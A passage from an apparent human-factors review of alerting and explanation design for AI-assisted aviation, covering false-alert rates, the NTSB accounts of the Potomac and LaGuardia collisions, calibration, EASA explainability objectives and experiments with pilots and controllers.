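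Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate from this that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisances. A follow-up paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), puts the figure at 62% for en-route facilities and 44% for terminals. The papers seem to define nuisance alerts differently. The lower figures match the share of alerts to which controllers did not respond. Adding the alerts that came after the controller had acted raises them to about 87% and 81%, which agrees with the earlier estimates. The higher range is the better guide to how often an alert gave the controller no new information.

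The usual worry is a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who hear many false alerts respond slowly to true ones or not at all. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with a larger share of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert, as they had in the FAA study.

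This result deserves weight because it comes from real traffic and tests the worry directly. But with only five facilities, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, these controllers were watching the traffic themselves and often didn't need the alert. A pilot asked by an AI-based system to validate an unexpected decision has no such independent picture, and may rely much more on how often earlier requests were worth answering.

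The share of false alerts can also be far higher than in the US centres. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of the 315 alerts to be false, partly because the system misaligned position data from different sensors. Controllers there had about one alert a day, and a true one every five or six months. The absence of a cry-wolf effect when 47% of alerts were false is weak evidence that there would be none when 99% are false.

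### Are misses worse than false alerts?

A person can depend on an alerting system in two ways. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while the system is silent. False alerts should weaken compliance. Missed alerts should weaken reliance, because a person who can't trust the system to warn them has to keep checking the traffic.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested an imperfect automated aid with two groups of 12 student pilots. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small traffic display in the corner showed a new aircraft every 10 seconds. The pilot had to pick out the aircraft that would come within 3 miles. The aid helped with this task but was wrong a quarter of the time. In every 80 aircraft, it made 10 misses and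 10 false alerts for the first group, and 4 misses and 16 false alerts for the second.

The second group did better at both tasks. They scored 3.38 at telling conflicts from non-conflicts, compared with 1.89 for the first group, on a scale where zero means guessing. Their tracking error was about 11% lower, which suggests they spent less time checking the traffic display while the aid was silent. They took about a second longer to respond when the tracking task was easy, which is some sign of a cry-wolf effect, but response times did not differ overall.

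The experiment supports setting a low threshold, but Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge limits to this finding. They could not fully explain the large gain in detection, and the second aid was slightly more accurate as well as more prone to false alerts. Conflicts were also unrealistically common, involving roughly half of the aircraft, so about 70% of the second aid's alerts were true. If only one encounter in 100 were a conflict, about 2% of its alerts would be true at the same hit and false-alert rates. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where most alerts are false.

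### Staged alerts and displayed likelihoods

A designer can use several thresholds instead of one. A staged alert begins quietly and becomes more noticeable as the event approaches, like the corrective and warning alerts in NASA's detect-and-avoid trials. In the forecast example above, the system could mark a pair of aircraft on the screen four minutes ahead and add a sound one minute ahead. A pair that will pass safely at 7 miles has a 16% chance of being marked but almost no chance of setting off the sound, so false alerts still occur but interrupt less.

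This works only if the later stage leaves enough time. If the intervention takes 95 seconds, as in the en-route example, an audible alert at one minute is too late. The controller then has to act on the early, less reliable stage, so the designer can't treat that stage as optional background information.

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend staged alerts for air traffic control and a suppression function like an alarm clock's snooze button. The controller silences an alert, and it returns automatically if the situation meets further criteria. This would let controllers silence alerts about problems they are already solving and still be warned if the solution fails.

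An alert can show how sure the system is. Wickens and Colcombe tested a simple version by adding a middle alert level, an amber border or the words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass close to the 3-mile limit. They expected pilots to divide their attention better by leaving the less serious alerts until they had a moment. The middle level brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two, and responses were slower when the tracking task was difficult, possibly because a busy person had one more kind of alert to interpret. Earlier experiments that they cite had found advantages, including better performance on the alerted task when the other task was hard, so it is still unclear whether a middle level helps.

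### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on both aircraft died. A conflict alert had begun in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision. This account follows the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

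One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes that evening. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was circling to land on runway 33. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning the crew would keep clear of the jet by watching it. The controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five airplanes approaching from the south. The NTSB thinks the instructor had probably got into the habit of answering before he had found the aircraft.

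| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert begins in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the jet in sight |
| 17 | The controller tells them to pass behind the jet, but a microphone press in the helicopter blocks the key words |
| 15 | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation, and the controller approves |
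| 7 | The conflict alert stops |
| 1 | The jet's nose begins to come up |
| 0 | The conflict alert starts again, and the aircraft collide |

When the alert began, the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. He waited for that crew's reply, then called the Army crew, starting with a question. FAA rules also provide for a safety alert, in which the controller says "traffic alert", gives the position of the other aircraft and advises a turn, climb or descent "immediately". Neither crew received one. The NTSB lists the missing safety alert among the causes and links it to the workload of the combined position and the tower team's loss of situation awareness.

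Conflict alerts were routine in that tower. The alert tone is audible in 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the last half hour, though some transmissions picked up the same alert. Radar replay shows that the alert activated five separate times in the last 18 minutes, or about 17 times an hour. Controllers told investigators that alerts often came for aircraft on diverging paths, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the conflict.

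Every one of those alerts gave the controller the same tone and flashing "CA". The system runs three calculations, which detect different kinds of conflict from the aircraft's present positions or projected paths, but the alert doesn't show which one triggered it. The controller has to study the radar display to judge how serious a conflict is. In her presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) listed desensitisation as a concern. She also noted that the controller expected the helicopter to keep clear of the jet because visual separation had worked so many times before.

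The case is weak evidence for the cry-wolf effect in its simplest form, since the controller called the helicopter within 6 seconds. It is better evidence that a controller can notice a true alert and still not learn from it that the conflict is unlike the previous four. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and then train controllers to use them. An FAA manager testified that software improvements already available could add colours or different sounds for the three calculations that set off alerts. That would be a small step, because the calculation behind an alert is only a rough guide to how dangerous the conflict is.

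### An alert that never came

On March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing on runway 4 at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that the tower had cleared to cross. The two pilots died and 39 people were injured, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, gave the controllers no alert. The system combines radar data with transponder signals and is used at 35 airports (Fortune, 2026).

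The fire truck had no transponder. Several vehicles were close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating, so the system never formed a high-confidence track of the truck, AVweb reported. Requiring such a track is a threshold that presumably prevents false alerts from stray radar returns, but here it led to a missed alert. Changing this threshold would have been a poor remedy because the problem was the quality of the data. In May 2025, the FAA had urged airports with these systems to fit transponders to their vehicles, and LaGuardia's emergency vehicles have since received trackers.

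An alert might not have changed the outcome. The jet was descending through 100 feet when the controller cleared the truck, according to AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the truck entered the runway less than 20 seconds before the impact, and that the NTSB's chair said in March that investigators had yet to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash. The controller saw the danger without an alert and called "stop, stop, stop". A firefighter in the truck heard the call but did not know at first whom it was for, according to the newspaper's account of the preliminary report.

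A false alert can also start a dangerous sequence of events. In Boston on June 20, 2026, an erroneous warning light slowed one aircraft's takeoff while a Delta flight had clearance to land. The controller became confused about which aircraft he had cleared, and the two ended up on a collision course, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported in *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026). The true-alert calculation counts false alerts but doesn't measure the harm each one causes, which depends on what else is happening at the time.

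### What changes with a learned model

None of this evidence comes from an AI-based system. The US conflict alert projects aircraft positions by fixed rules, Wickens and Colcombe scripted their aid's errors in advance, and the accident accounts describe no AI in ASDE-X. The same arithmetic applies to a trained model, because it depends only on how often the output is right. Unlike these systems, a trained model can attach a confidence to each output, and it can meet conditions that differ from those it was trained for.

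A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the alerts marked "80%" turn out to be true. Calibration depends on the base rate, the share of encounters that are conflicts, which is often artificial in training data. Because real conflicts are rare, a developer may train the model on a set in which half of the encounters are conflicts. Suppose the model gives a conflict a probability of 90%, and that figure is correct for the training set. The evidence has then raised the odds from even to 9 to 1. In airspace where one encounter in 100 is a conflict, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A controller who sees "90%" would be badly misled. The developer can correct for this, but only with a good estimate of the base rate where the system will operate, which may vary between sectors and between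 day and night.

Calibration can also fail altogether when the model is used outside its operational design domain, the conditions for which its developers designed and tested it. For example, a traffic model trained on airliners may produce a confident prediction for a drone that manoeuvres differently. Since the model's confidence may be wrong in these cases, the system needs a separate check on whether the model can handle the inputs, and a way to warn the end user when it cannot.

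A warning that the system is outside its limits can itself be false. Suppose the system is outside its limits in one of every 1,000 periods of operation, and the monitor detects 95% of these but also gives a false warning in 1% of normal periods. Only about 9% of the warnings are true. If each warning obliges a controller to stop using the tool and work by hand, the monitor will disrupt far more normal periods than abnormal ones. A designer could add a quieter early warning for conditions near the limits, such as a deteriorating radar feed, and interrupt the controller only when the system is clearly outside them.

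Unlike a conflict alert, this warning means that the absence of a conflict message is now little or no evidence that there is no conflict, so the controller has to resume checks that the system had been doing. The warning therefore has to identify which function the person can no longer rely on, and come early enough for the person to take it over. The message "AI confidence low" doesn't identify the function or give the person enough time. Pilots and controllers also need a practised procedure for what to do next and for when they may rely on the system again.

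EASA observes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase the end user's trust in the system, and that poor reliability can drive a person to switch the system off. Lower trust is the right response to a true warning, but false warnings make people distrust a system that is working. The base rates in these calculations are guesses until a system enters service. EASA recommends recording enough data to detect deviations from expected behaviour and follow long-term trends, which would let an applicant replace the guesses with counts. With a record of each warning and what followed it, an operator can calculate the share of warnings that were true and adjust the threshold.

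## How much to explain, and when

A person who has to accept or refuse a system's decision needs grounds for doing so. EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for information that lets the end user understand, during operations, how the system reached its output. Engineers and accident investigators need explanations too, but they can spend weeks studying a model's behaviour, while a pilot on approach has only seconds, some of which go to reading the explanation. A designer therefore has to decide what to leave out and what to explain at another time, such as during training.

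### The eight objectives

Issue 02 contains eight objectives on the content and timing of explanations. The last column of the table applies each objective to the landing gear decision. EASA itself uses the gear only as an example of timing, so the other entries are illustrations.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Landing gear example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for an explanation of each output that matters to the end user's tasks | Decide whether the pilot needs a reason at all |
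| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Avoid "Gear down", which could be a proposal or a report |
| EXP-12 | Make explanations relevant to judging the decision | Show the airspeed next to the gear limit |
| EXP-13 | Define the level of detail | One line on a busy approach, more on a quiet one |
| EXP-14 | Let the end user adjust the detail, if the system allows customisation | A pilot new to the aircraft chooses longer messages |
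| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation will be available | Before the gear moves |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation, or more detail, on request | The pilot can ask why the gear is coming down now |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | The stated reason is the real one |

EXP-12 matters most for a cross-check because it treats an explanation as relevant if the person can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests six things an explanation might contain: the goal of the action; the assumptions and context behind the system's training; the system's usual way of reasoning; the circumstances it took into account; any trade-off it made between operational needs, cost and risk; and the sources of its data. The last item comes from crew practice, where two pilots who got the weather from different sources may disagree even though neither misread anything.

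A gear message that covered all six could easily be 60 words long. Reading it at an ordinary speed takes about 15 seconds, and an aircraft flying at 180 knots covers three quarters of a nautical mile in that time. The pilot can judge the decision from much less, such as the airspeed, the gear limit and the distance to the runway. The pilot's training course can cover how the system was trained and how it usually reasons.

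EXP-17 is a single sentence, and EASA offers no means of compliance for it. Presumably a valid explanation gives the real reason for the output. That reason can be hard to establish, because developers often can't read it from a trained model and have to reconstruct it with a second method. Suppose the message gives high airspeed as the reason for lowering the gear, but the model was responding only to the distance from the runway. The message would be clear and relevant, but wrong. An applicant could look for such errors by changing the stated factor in a simulation. If the system still lowers the gear at a much lower airspeed, high airspeed was probably not the reason.

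### Detail and its cost

EASA describes a trade-off in how detailed an explanation should be. A detailed explanation may give the end user the best understanding, but it takes mental effort to process and can slow the exchange at a critical moment. A very short one may leave the user unsure what the system is doing, which also slows the exchange. The right amount of detail depends on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much they trust the system.

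Time pressure favours short explanations, and low workload leaves room for longer ones. EASA reasonably expects novices to need more detail than experienced users, but novices also tend to have less attention to spare, so the longest messages would go to the people least able to absorb them in flight. Moving the extra detail into training, or onto a page that the pilot can open on request, avoids some of this problem.

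Trust is a doubtful guide to how much detail a cross-check should give. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may ask for more. That plausibly describes what people want, but a pilot who trusts the system too much is the one most likely to approve a bad decision, and giving that pilot less detail removes evidence that might have prompted a refusal. It would be safer to vary the detail with how consequential and how unusual the decision is.

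Under EXP-14, the designer can choose a default level of detail, the end user can set a preference beforehand, or the system can adapt to circumstances within limits the designer has fixed. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators who chose how much information to see used automation no more accurately than operators with a fixed setting. An airline might still offer the choice because pilots like it, but it shouldn't expect better checks.

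### Before, during and after the action

The timing guidance begins before the flight. EASA calls what people learn in training "latent explainability" because they can use it later to work out why the system is acting. A pilot who has learned that the system normally lowers the gear about six miles from the runway needs no explanation when it proposes to do so at six miles. If it proposes the same thing at twelve, the pilot knows at once that something is different. EASA also suggests telling pilots beforehand about any changes their airline has made to the system, because they could otherwise interpret its behaviour using the wrong rules.

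During operations, an AI system should inform the crew before it acts if the outcome affects the conduct of the flight. In EASA's example, a message before the landing gear is lowered prepares the crew for the change in performance and avoids startling them. The information can be "for acknowledgement or not", so the example covers both simple notices and requests for validation. A notice only has to prepare the pilot for the added drag, while a request for validation must also include enough information for the pilot to decide whether to refuse.

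EASA wants the system to explain strategic matters with a long-term effect on the operation while it is acting. The more the information concerns short-term tactics, the more of it the system should give beforehand. By this rule, the system should explain why it is lowering the gear before it does so, but can explain a fuel-saving descent profile during the descent. The rule doesn't suit a strategic decision that needs a cross-check, because a pilot who learns the reason for a diversion only after the aircraft has turned can still reverse the diversion but has not checked it before it took effect.

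An explanation can also come after the action, to answer the end user's question, update their situation awareness, or build trust for the next occasion. EASA includes time-critical situations here because it considers a real-time explanation neither necessary nor useful in them. For example, pilots learn in training why they should obey the instructions of TCAS, the collision avoidance system.

This seems to conflict with EASA's guidance that people in time-critical situations require concise explanations. One way to reconcile the two is to separate the evidence for a decision from the account of how the system reached it. A pilot who must validate the gear decision in five seconds can use the airspeed and the limit, and can learn about the model's reasoning after landing. If the person can't absorb even the evidence in time, asking them to validate the decision doesn't provide a real check.

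*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* partly supports this view. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Displays that showed more of the automation's reasoning improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. So an explanation can help with a short decision. But 12 seconds is more than twice the response time that TCAS assumes, so the experiment provides little evidence about decisions that urgent.

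### Experiments on showing more

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much of a system's workings its user can see. In a typical experiment, a basic display shows only what the system proposes. A more transparent display adds the reasons for the proposal, and the most transparent one also adds the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. The experimenter then compares how well people do with each display.

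The evidence on transparency is generally favourable. Reviews and meta-analyses, including *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), have linked greater transparency with more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. But Rajabiyazdi, in a meta-analysis of ten studies, could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. These results may be compatible, because rejecting bad advice is only one part of performing a task, and displays that help in one setting may not help in another.

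*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments and shows some of these differences. Six of the experiments resemble a cross-check, because participants had to respond to a system's proposals. In three of the six, transparency made people better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, and in another it had no effect. Workload did not change in any of the six. Responses were faster in two experiments, slower in one and no different in another. An applicant therefore can't assume that an explanation will make up for its reading time by making the decision easier.

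Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no effect, partly depending on how they measured it. The content of the explanation may also matter. In a simulated nuclear control room, licensed operators reported better awareness when spoken messages told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when the messages only named the equipment. In another experiment, people supervised a robot on a track. Its messages stated what it had detected and how it was turning, and a longer version added that the turn would avoid a collision. The longer messages increased workload, apparently because there was more to read, and improved neither awareness nor performance. People had probably already guessed the added information.

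In the nuclear experiments, operators also did better when details about the automation appeared next to the equipment concerned. When the researchers introduced automation that ran the whole plant and showed its activities on separate displays, operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. A cockpit designer could make the same mistake by explaining a gear decision on a screen away from the airspeed display.

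These results may not fully apply to pilots and controllers. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the task, mostly students and members of the public. More than half had a military setting, and only two concerned civil aviation.

Some newer experiments conflict on whether transparency improves accuracy. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, which also studied uncrewed vehicles, found that transparency improved accuracy, decision time and workload.

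Some participants in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* were also told when their trust in the automation was inappropriate and advised to check the display carefully, but this did not make them more accurate. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that transparency did not improve accuracy or affect workload. Participants with the more transparent display checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions.

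Less checking can be good or bad. People may check less because the display already shows the evidence, or because they take a well-presented reason as a sign that someone has done the checking for them. In one experiment in the 2022 review, airline pilots acting as ground operators had to check the diversions that a flight planner recommended. They verified the plans less when the planner showed more of its reasoning, which could be for either reason. To tell which explanation is right, an applicant has to include wrong proposals in the test and count how many people approve them.

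### Controllers and their own solutions

Controllers usually have a preferred way of solving a conflict, and an explanation may not persuade them to accept another. The European research project MAHALO compared explaining a proposal with making it resemble the controller's own solution. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The data from two were faulty, and the other 32 had about 19 years of experience on average.

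In each run, an automated agent handled the routine traffic and proposed a new heading for one of two aircraft in conflict. The proposal matched the controller's own preferences, the group's preferences, or an optimum that the software calculated without regard to either. The explanation had three levels. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest added text that included the separation the system was aiming for.

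The main effects that Westin and colleagues report in their abstract all come from how closely the advice resembled the controllers' own preferences. This resemblance influenced how well controllers resolved conflicts, whether they accepted the advice and how far they agreed with it. The intended separation was particularly important when the software proposed its own optimum, and controllers responded more favourably if it was close to the margin they liked to keep. A controller who wants eight miles between two aircraft will still want to change a turn that leaves six, even if the advice includes a text stating that distance.

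The experiment was not an ideal test of explanations, because the controllers saw each of two conflicts nine times, which left less to explain with each repetition. The researchers also had too little data to train an adequate model of each controller, so they built the personal proposals from patterns in that controller's earlier solutions. A proposal that resembles the controller's own solution is less useful as a cross-check because it can repeat the controller's mistakes. If the controller tends to leave too small a margin, the system will propose the same margin and the controller will probably approve it.

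A more recent study found a clearer benefit from explanations. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experts and 10 students in the last stage of controller training. The experts had on average 15 years of operational experience, though seven were instructors and the others had moved into research or training. Software proposed solutions to conflicts, either without an explanation or with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that explains the output visually. Brain-wave recordings indicated a lower workload with the heatmap, and participants were more willing to use the system. Both effects appeared regardless of expertise, which counts against the idea that only novices need an explanation.

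The study covered workload, acceptance and willingness to use the system, so it doesn't show that the heatmap helped anyone catch a wrong solution. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that controllers benefit most from explanations when they disagree with the system or have to document a decision. When the system proposes what controllers expected, an explanation is often unnecessary and may overload them. A designer could therefore show the reasons immediately for unusual proposals and one click away for ordinary ones.

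### Recommendations and continuous support

All of these experiments begin with a system's answer and test how much to say about it. The person then tends to reason backwards from the answer, looking for objections. A system can instead supply information while the person is still forming a view. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches for diversions, in which a crew has to choose another airport because the flight can't continue to its destination.

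The participants were 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers. Each flew an Airbus A320 simulation alone, with a tablet that listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- The baseline version showed the list only after an emergency began, without any assistance from AI.
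- The recommendation version ranked the airports after an emergency began and marked up to three as recommendations.
- The continuous version was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. It adjusted the highlights to the type of emergency but never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

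One scenario tested whether pilots would look beyond the system's advice. About an hour before landing at Hamburg, they learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved in an engine-failure scenario, compared with baseline |
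|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The recommendation group did significantly worse than the baseline group at considering traffic. The two members who did consider it had both ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. The pilots had heard about the system's limits less than two hours earlier, so this result is a reason not to rely too heavily on latent explainability. Pilots can know that a system leaves things out without remembering, when they make a decision, what it has left out.

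The evidence that continuous support protects pilots is much weaker. With eight pilots in each group, the difference between 6 and 4 could easily be due to chance. The test that Zhang and colleagues used for the baseline comparison gives a p-value of about 0.3. The highlights also introduced a bias by marking slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it, but many of those who saw it marked in red found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe.

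Recommendations alone did not produce faster decisions than continuous support. In a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack, pilots who had both decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca for an urgent emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice, while pilots with only the recommendation had to check it first. This is consistent with *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), which reports that additional information improved performance only when recommendations came with it.

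Preparation is useful only while it stays current. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine before choosing an airport. By then the aircraft had moved a long way, and they had to reorient themselves. A system that relies on what the pilot knew before an emergency may need to briefly show what has changed since.

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the greatest benefit was having a lot of information at a glance. Seventeen wanted recommendations or found them helpful, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Few asked how the AI worked. Three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation and four how it weighted its criteria, but seventeen wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Zhang and colleagues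 summarise the pilots' main question as "How does the information fit my intention?"

The distinction is useful for EXP-12. A gear message might predict that the aircraft will reach its target speed four miles from the runway. A pilot who intends to extend the flaps early needs to know whether the prediction assumes early extension. An accurate list of the factors that most influenced the model might not tell the pilot this.

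Some pilots suggested that the system hold back its recommendation until they had reached their own decision. One compared this with good crew practice, in which the captain avoids naming an airport first because the first officer is then likely just to agree. Waiting could work for a diversion with an hour to spare. It suits HF-04 less well, because the system has already made its decision when it requests validation, and the pilot may not have time to make a separate one. Continuous support could at least give the pilot a view of the situation before the request arrives.

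The experiment has other limits besides its size. Each pilot worked alone, lacked some of the usual tools, and had to announce a decision but not carry it out. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula instead of a trained model.

### An assistant for the approach

SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023) shows how a designer might divide information over the last few minutes of a flight. An approach is stable if the aircraft meets the airline's criteria for things like speed, flight path and configuration. If it doesn't meet them by a certain height, usually 1,000 feet above the airport, the crew should go around (break off the landing and climb away). SafeTeam, a European research project, wanted the assistant to warn pilots of an unstable approach before they reached that height. It classified the assistant as Level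 1B because the pilots make every decision.

| Point in the flight | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 15 to 20 miles from the runway | Collects data but shows no prediction |
| Start of the final approach, typically 6 to 11 miles out | Predicts whether the approach will be unstable and shows the contributing factors |
| 1,000 feet, about 3 miles out | Reports whether the approach is actually unstable, and why |
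| After the flight | Provides a record of its predictions, its alerts and the pilots' actions |

At 160 knots, the aircraft takes between one and three minutes to descend from the start of the final approach to 1,000 feet. In that time the crew can still correct a high speed or lower the gear, so it is useful to predict an unstable approach and explain the causes. Below 1,000 feet the main decision is whether to go around, and why the approach is unstable matters less than the fact that it is. Pilots wanted the display to reflect this, with a subtle indication for a prediction and a prominent one for an approach that is already unstable.

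The pilots SafeTeam consulted did not want percentages. Some suggested messages of two or three words that named the problem and its direction, such as "Unstable - Airspeed Low". They disagreed about whether the assistant should also give instructions. Some wanted it to tell them by what point to lower the gear or extend the speed brakes, but participants in another workshop rejected this guidance because they wanted to maintain their flying skills.

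Naming the problem also makes a false warning easier to dismiss. A pilot can compare "Airspeed Low" with the airspeed indicator in a second, but has to search several instruments to assess a warning that reads only "Unstable". False warnings could be common. SafeTeam cites an earlier model, trained on approaches to Newark, that identified 64% of unstable approaches from six miles out, and 76% of its warnings were correct. However, its developers had classed 48% of all approaches as unstable, compared with the 3% to 5% that SafeTeam quotes from the Flight Safety Foundation. If the model had the same hit and false-alert rates where 4% of approaches were unstable, only about 13% of its warnings would be correct.

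Pilots also disagreed about whether the assistant should tell them when the approach had become stable again. Some wanted to know that the situation was improving, and others thought the extra message would overload them. A good argument for including it is that a warning might disappear either because the pilot has corrected the speed or because the aircraft is outside the conditions the model can handle and the prediction has switched off. Unless the display distinguishes the two, a pilot could assume the speed has been corrected and continue an approach that is still unstable.

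## Which sense to use: sight, hearing or touch

A pilot can miss a message even when it comes early enough and has the right amount of detail. A pilot looking out at the runway won't read a line of text on a side display, and one listening to the controller may miss a spoken request. The noticing step in the time calculation then takes much longer than the designer allowed, or never happens.

### Multiple resource theory

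Two tasks interfere with each other less if they use different mental resources. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), divides these resources along four dimensions:

- Stage: perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action.
- Code: spatial information, or words.
- Sense: sight, or hearing.
- Type of vision: focal vision, for reading and recognising things, or ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and registers orientation and movement.

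A simple version of the theory scores the predicted interference between two tasks from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each dimension on which both tasks need the same resource. The table gives illustrative scores for a landing gear request, counted as an easy task.

| What the pilot is doing | Request as text | Request by voice |
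|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand (difficult) | 6 | 4 |
| Listening to a controller (easy) | 4 | 5 |

Voice is better for a pilot flying by hand, and text is slightly better for a pilot listening to the radio. Text still interferes with listening because both involve words. Wickens stresses that interference scores can compare designs but can't show whether a design is acceptable. In a driving simulator, the scores accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards but predicted lane keeping poorly.

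An air traffic control simulation showed the advantage the theory predicts. Ho, Nikolic and Sarter, in *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management* (2001), had 32 students direct traffic on a screen and interrupted them with a second task of counting fast pulses, which were flashes on the screen, beeps in a headset or vibrations on the wrists. Participants did 37.5% of the beep tasks and 37.1% of the vibration tasks while continuing to direct traffic, but only 16.0% of the flash tasks.

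These students communicated with aircraft by data link, which sends messages digitally instead of by voice, so they didn't have to listen to pilots. Working controllers often do, which would probably make beeps less useful but affect vibrations less. Counting pulses is also much simpler than judging a proposed turn.

Helleberg and Wickens (2003), in *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, found that pilots did better with a visual display than with voice, although theory seems to favour voice because flying already occupies the eyes. Fifteen flight instructors each flew a simulator alone, watched for other aircraft and read back instructions from air traffic control.

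| Format of instructions | Readback errors | Extra time to spot other aircraft, compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3% | – |
| Synthetic voice | 10% | 27% |
| Both | 4% | 13% |

The pilots also flew more accurately with text than with voice. One reason was that they looked down to write the spoken instructions on a clipboard, which took more visual attention than reading the text. But when they had both formats, they flew less accurately than with text alone, even though they looked at the instruments just as much. Helleberg and Wickens attribute this to sound's tendency to interrupt a visual task, even when that task is more important.

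The instructions contained up to six items, such as a heading and a radio frequency. A gear request is shorter and easier to remember, so voice would probably do less badly for one. A beep came before every instruction, including the text ones, so the best format was a short sound followed by text that stayed on the screen, which is a sensible starting point for a cross-check.

### Alarms that pilots do not hear

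A person can miss a signal even when the sense it uses is free. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), Dehais and colleagues had 28 general aviation pilots make two simulated landings, one of which involved windshear, a sudden change in the wind. An alarm sounded in both landings. It indicated a problem with the landing gear, according to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014). Every pilot noticed the alarm in the landing without windshear, but 11 of the 28 (39%) did not report it or react appropriately in the windshear landing.

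This failure to hear something because attention is elsewhere is called inattentional deafness. The windshear mainly made the flying harder, so a system that checked only whether the radio was quiet could have classed the pilots' hearing as available. Under the simple scoring, too, a sound conflicts little with hand-flying. The missing factor is probably a general limit on attention that all the senses share.

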